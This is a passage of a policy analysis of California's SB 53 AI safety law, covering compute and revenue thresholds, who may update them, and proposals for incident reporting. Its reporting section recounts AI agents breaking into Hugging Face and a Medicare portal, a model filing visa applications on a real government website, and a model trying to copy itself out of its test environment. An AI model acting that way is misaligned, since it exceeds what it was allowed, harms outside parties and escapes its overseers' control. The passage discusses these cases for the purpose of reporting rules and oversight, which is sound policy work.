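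Specialised biological models are far below the threshold as well. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025 to analyse and write DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

SB 53's threshold is about 45 times as high. A much larger version might still not be covered, because the act applies only to models designed for a wide range of tasks.

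However, this is an argument for covering more models, whereas the veto left California without a frontier AI law for another year. Biden's executive order had already widened coverage by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 was trained with about 22 times that amount. California could add a similar threshold and keep 10^26 for general-purpose models.

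Another reply is that a compute threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as an initial filter and let further tests determine which precautions a model needs. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, answered in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to filter models well.

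Hooker's criticism applies strongly to a threshold that nobody updates. But the largest models still tend to reach new general abilities first, and smaller ones follow. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within about a year. A law that covers only the largest models could therefore give the state some warning of what small models will soon be able to do. The warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and SB 53 gives the state no power over the small models.

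Newsom has since moved closer to SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, which would have required a "kill switch" for powerful models. His September 2026 order revived that idea, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

### Who can change the numbers

SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the compute threshold as training became more efficient. The Government Operations Agency would have issued new compute figures by January 2027 and every year after, and, according to LegiPlex, a board would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. The $100 million cost test would have stayed in the statute, limiting what the agency could do. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^24 operations, the law would not have covered a start-up that spent $5 million on training.

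An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee recorded that by September 2025 legislators had replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

Removing this power made sense because the attorney general also brings the lawsuits. The revenue threshold was then $100 million, so an attorney general who wanted to sue a laboratory with $80 million in revenue could have proposed lowering it to $75 million. The new threshold would have applied to every company, and only to later conduct, but the attorney general would have known which companies it would cover.

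Today, only California's legislature can change the numbers in SB 53, and doing so takes time. If the department recommends a new compute threshold on 1 January 2027 and legislators pass it that year, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, 27 months after the signing, the compute needed for the same performance will have fallen about tenfold at Epoch AI's rate, to roughly 10^25 operations. Legislators can make a bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

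New York's system falls between the two. Its legislature set the thresholds in the RAISE Act, so the state's new office can't change the 10^26 figure. But the office could probably make rules that affect whether models near that figure exceed it, for example by specifying how to count recomputed steps or synthetic data.

The European Union delegates more, letting the European Commission change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold itself. The Commission can also treat a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. This second power would address Newsom's objection about dangerous small models, but it also means that a developer can't be sure of avoiding the heavier duties by staying below the threshold.

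Delegation can be slow. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and left a federal agency to work out the details. Four years later, a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on a proposed federal framework for AI. The institute warns that "critical safety incident" could have the same problem.

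SB 1047 struck the best balance for updating the compute threshold. An agency that didn't bring the lawsuits would have updated the threshold, which is a technical number, and a limit in the statute would have protected small companies. The case for letting an agency set the casualty threshold is much weaker, because engineers have no special knowledge of whether 50 deaths or 100 should count as a catastrophe.

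### Proposals to change who is covered

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations, on the compute and revenue thresholds, are due on 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a due date every January through 2039.

A federal law could largely determine what the department recommends. SB 53 requires the department to align its proposals with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the act's purposes. Two federal proposals use different compute thresholds. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses 10^26, the same as California. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 uses 10^25, according to 24/7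 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The lower threshold of 10^25 operations would cover many more models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it by June 2025, and Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, a training run at the lower threshold costs $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But even 306 models would come from a small fraction of Silicon Valley's companies, because most companies there use other developers' models. The lower threshold also has a better technical basis than Sacks's criticism suggests, because by 2028 close to 10^25 operations may be enough to match a 2025 frontier model.

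In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose attaching the main duties to companies rather than to models, for example to companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its secrets and uses models in-house. A company-based threshold would also stay the same when developers shift compute from training models to running them.

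A threshold of $1 billion in AI research spending would cover a laboratory that spends that much but has few customers, which SB 53's revenue test misses. But the law would need to define AI research carefully. Airbnb, for example, spent about $2 billion on product development in 2024, and its accounts don't show how much of that was for AI. A spending threshold would also miss a laboratory that matched the leaders on $300 million a year, but keeping a compute threshold as well would cover that laboratory if its model was large enough.

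California's government has proposed the widest change. In September 2026, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the Government Operations Agency to assess stronger safety laws. One option was to place independent evaluators inside every large frontier developer. The $500 million revenue threshold would then matter more, because only developers above it would have to host evaluators.

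The agency's report came out on 18 November. The official summary, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists recommendations including baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, state authority to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If the standards cover every AI company, the compute and revenue thresholds would no longer determine which companies have basic safety duties, though they could still determine which have heavier ones. That would meet Newsom's old objection about small models, but it would also mean regulating thousands of companies whose products are very unlikely to kill anyone.

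Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide how hard to push. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify*, is more cautious. Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's policy for years, and warn that acting too early can lock in a policy that doesn't work. Their summary proposes no replacement for the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but it calls for California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

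### Proposals to change what developers report

Most proposals on incident reporting would rely less on the casualty and damage thresholds. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no known breakout by an AI model has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. They also describe long reporting delays. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that one of the company's agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox.

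OpenAI's August 2026 proposal to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation defines a serious incident narrowly. The Next Web quotes the definition as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It sets no minimum for injuries or financial damage, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. But it covers only attacks that could compromise confidential information. If an agent got past a hospital's security and switched off its ventilators without being able to reach any records, the definition wouldn't cover the attack, although SB 53 might if a patient was hurt.

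In his September order, Newsom asked for a definition that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The simplest change would be to remove the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. The legislature would then have to define "loss of control", because death or injury would no longer limit what counts. If each of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit became reportable, the state would need enough staff to tell the serious ones from minor faults.

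GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, goes further. It would require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. The proposals would treat some cases quite differently:

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
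| Agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Only if the deception item applies | Probably | Yes |
| A model under test files 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website | No | Probably not | Probably |
| A model tries to copy itself out of its test environment, but a filter stops it | Only if the deception item applies | No | Yes, as a near miss |

The visa applications are a real case, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form wouldn't load, so the model used the State Department's real website instead. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode voluntarily.

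A near miss has no victims to count, but a rule can use other measurements. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other as a near midair collision if there was a possibility of a crash. Pilots can also report a collision hazard at a greater distance. An AI law could require a report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission, or runs for more than an hour after a stop command. Developers could check their logs for these events without estimating how many people might have died.

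Removing the casualty threshold doesn't end disputes about wording. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

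Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a federal reporting process. California's emergency office can designate a suitable federal reporting standard for use under SB 53, so a federal process that defines incidents more broadly could change what developers report before the legislature amends the act.

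Matias and Zhang would extend incident reporting beyond frontier models, because people can now build capable agents from open models. The duty to report would then depend on what an agent did, so the developer wouldn't have to know whether the agent's model took more than 10^26 operations to train. But when an agent runs on a downloaded model, the law would have to specify who must report, whether that is the person running the agent, the company that built it or the model's original developer, who may not know that the agent exists.
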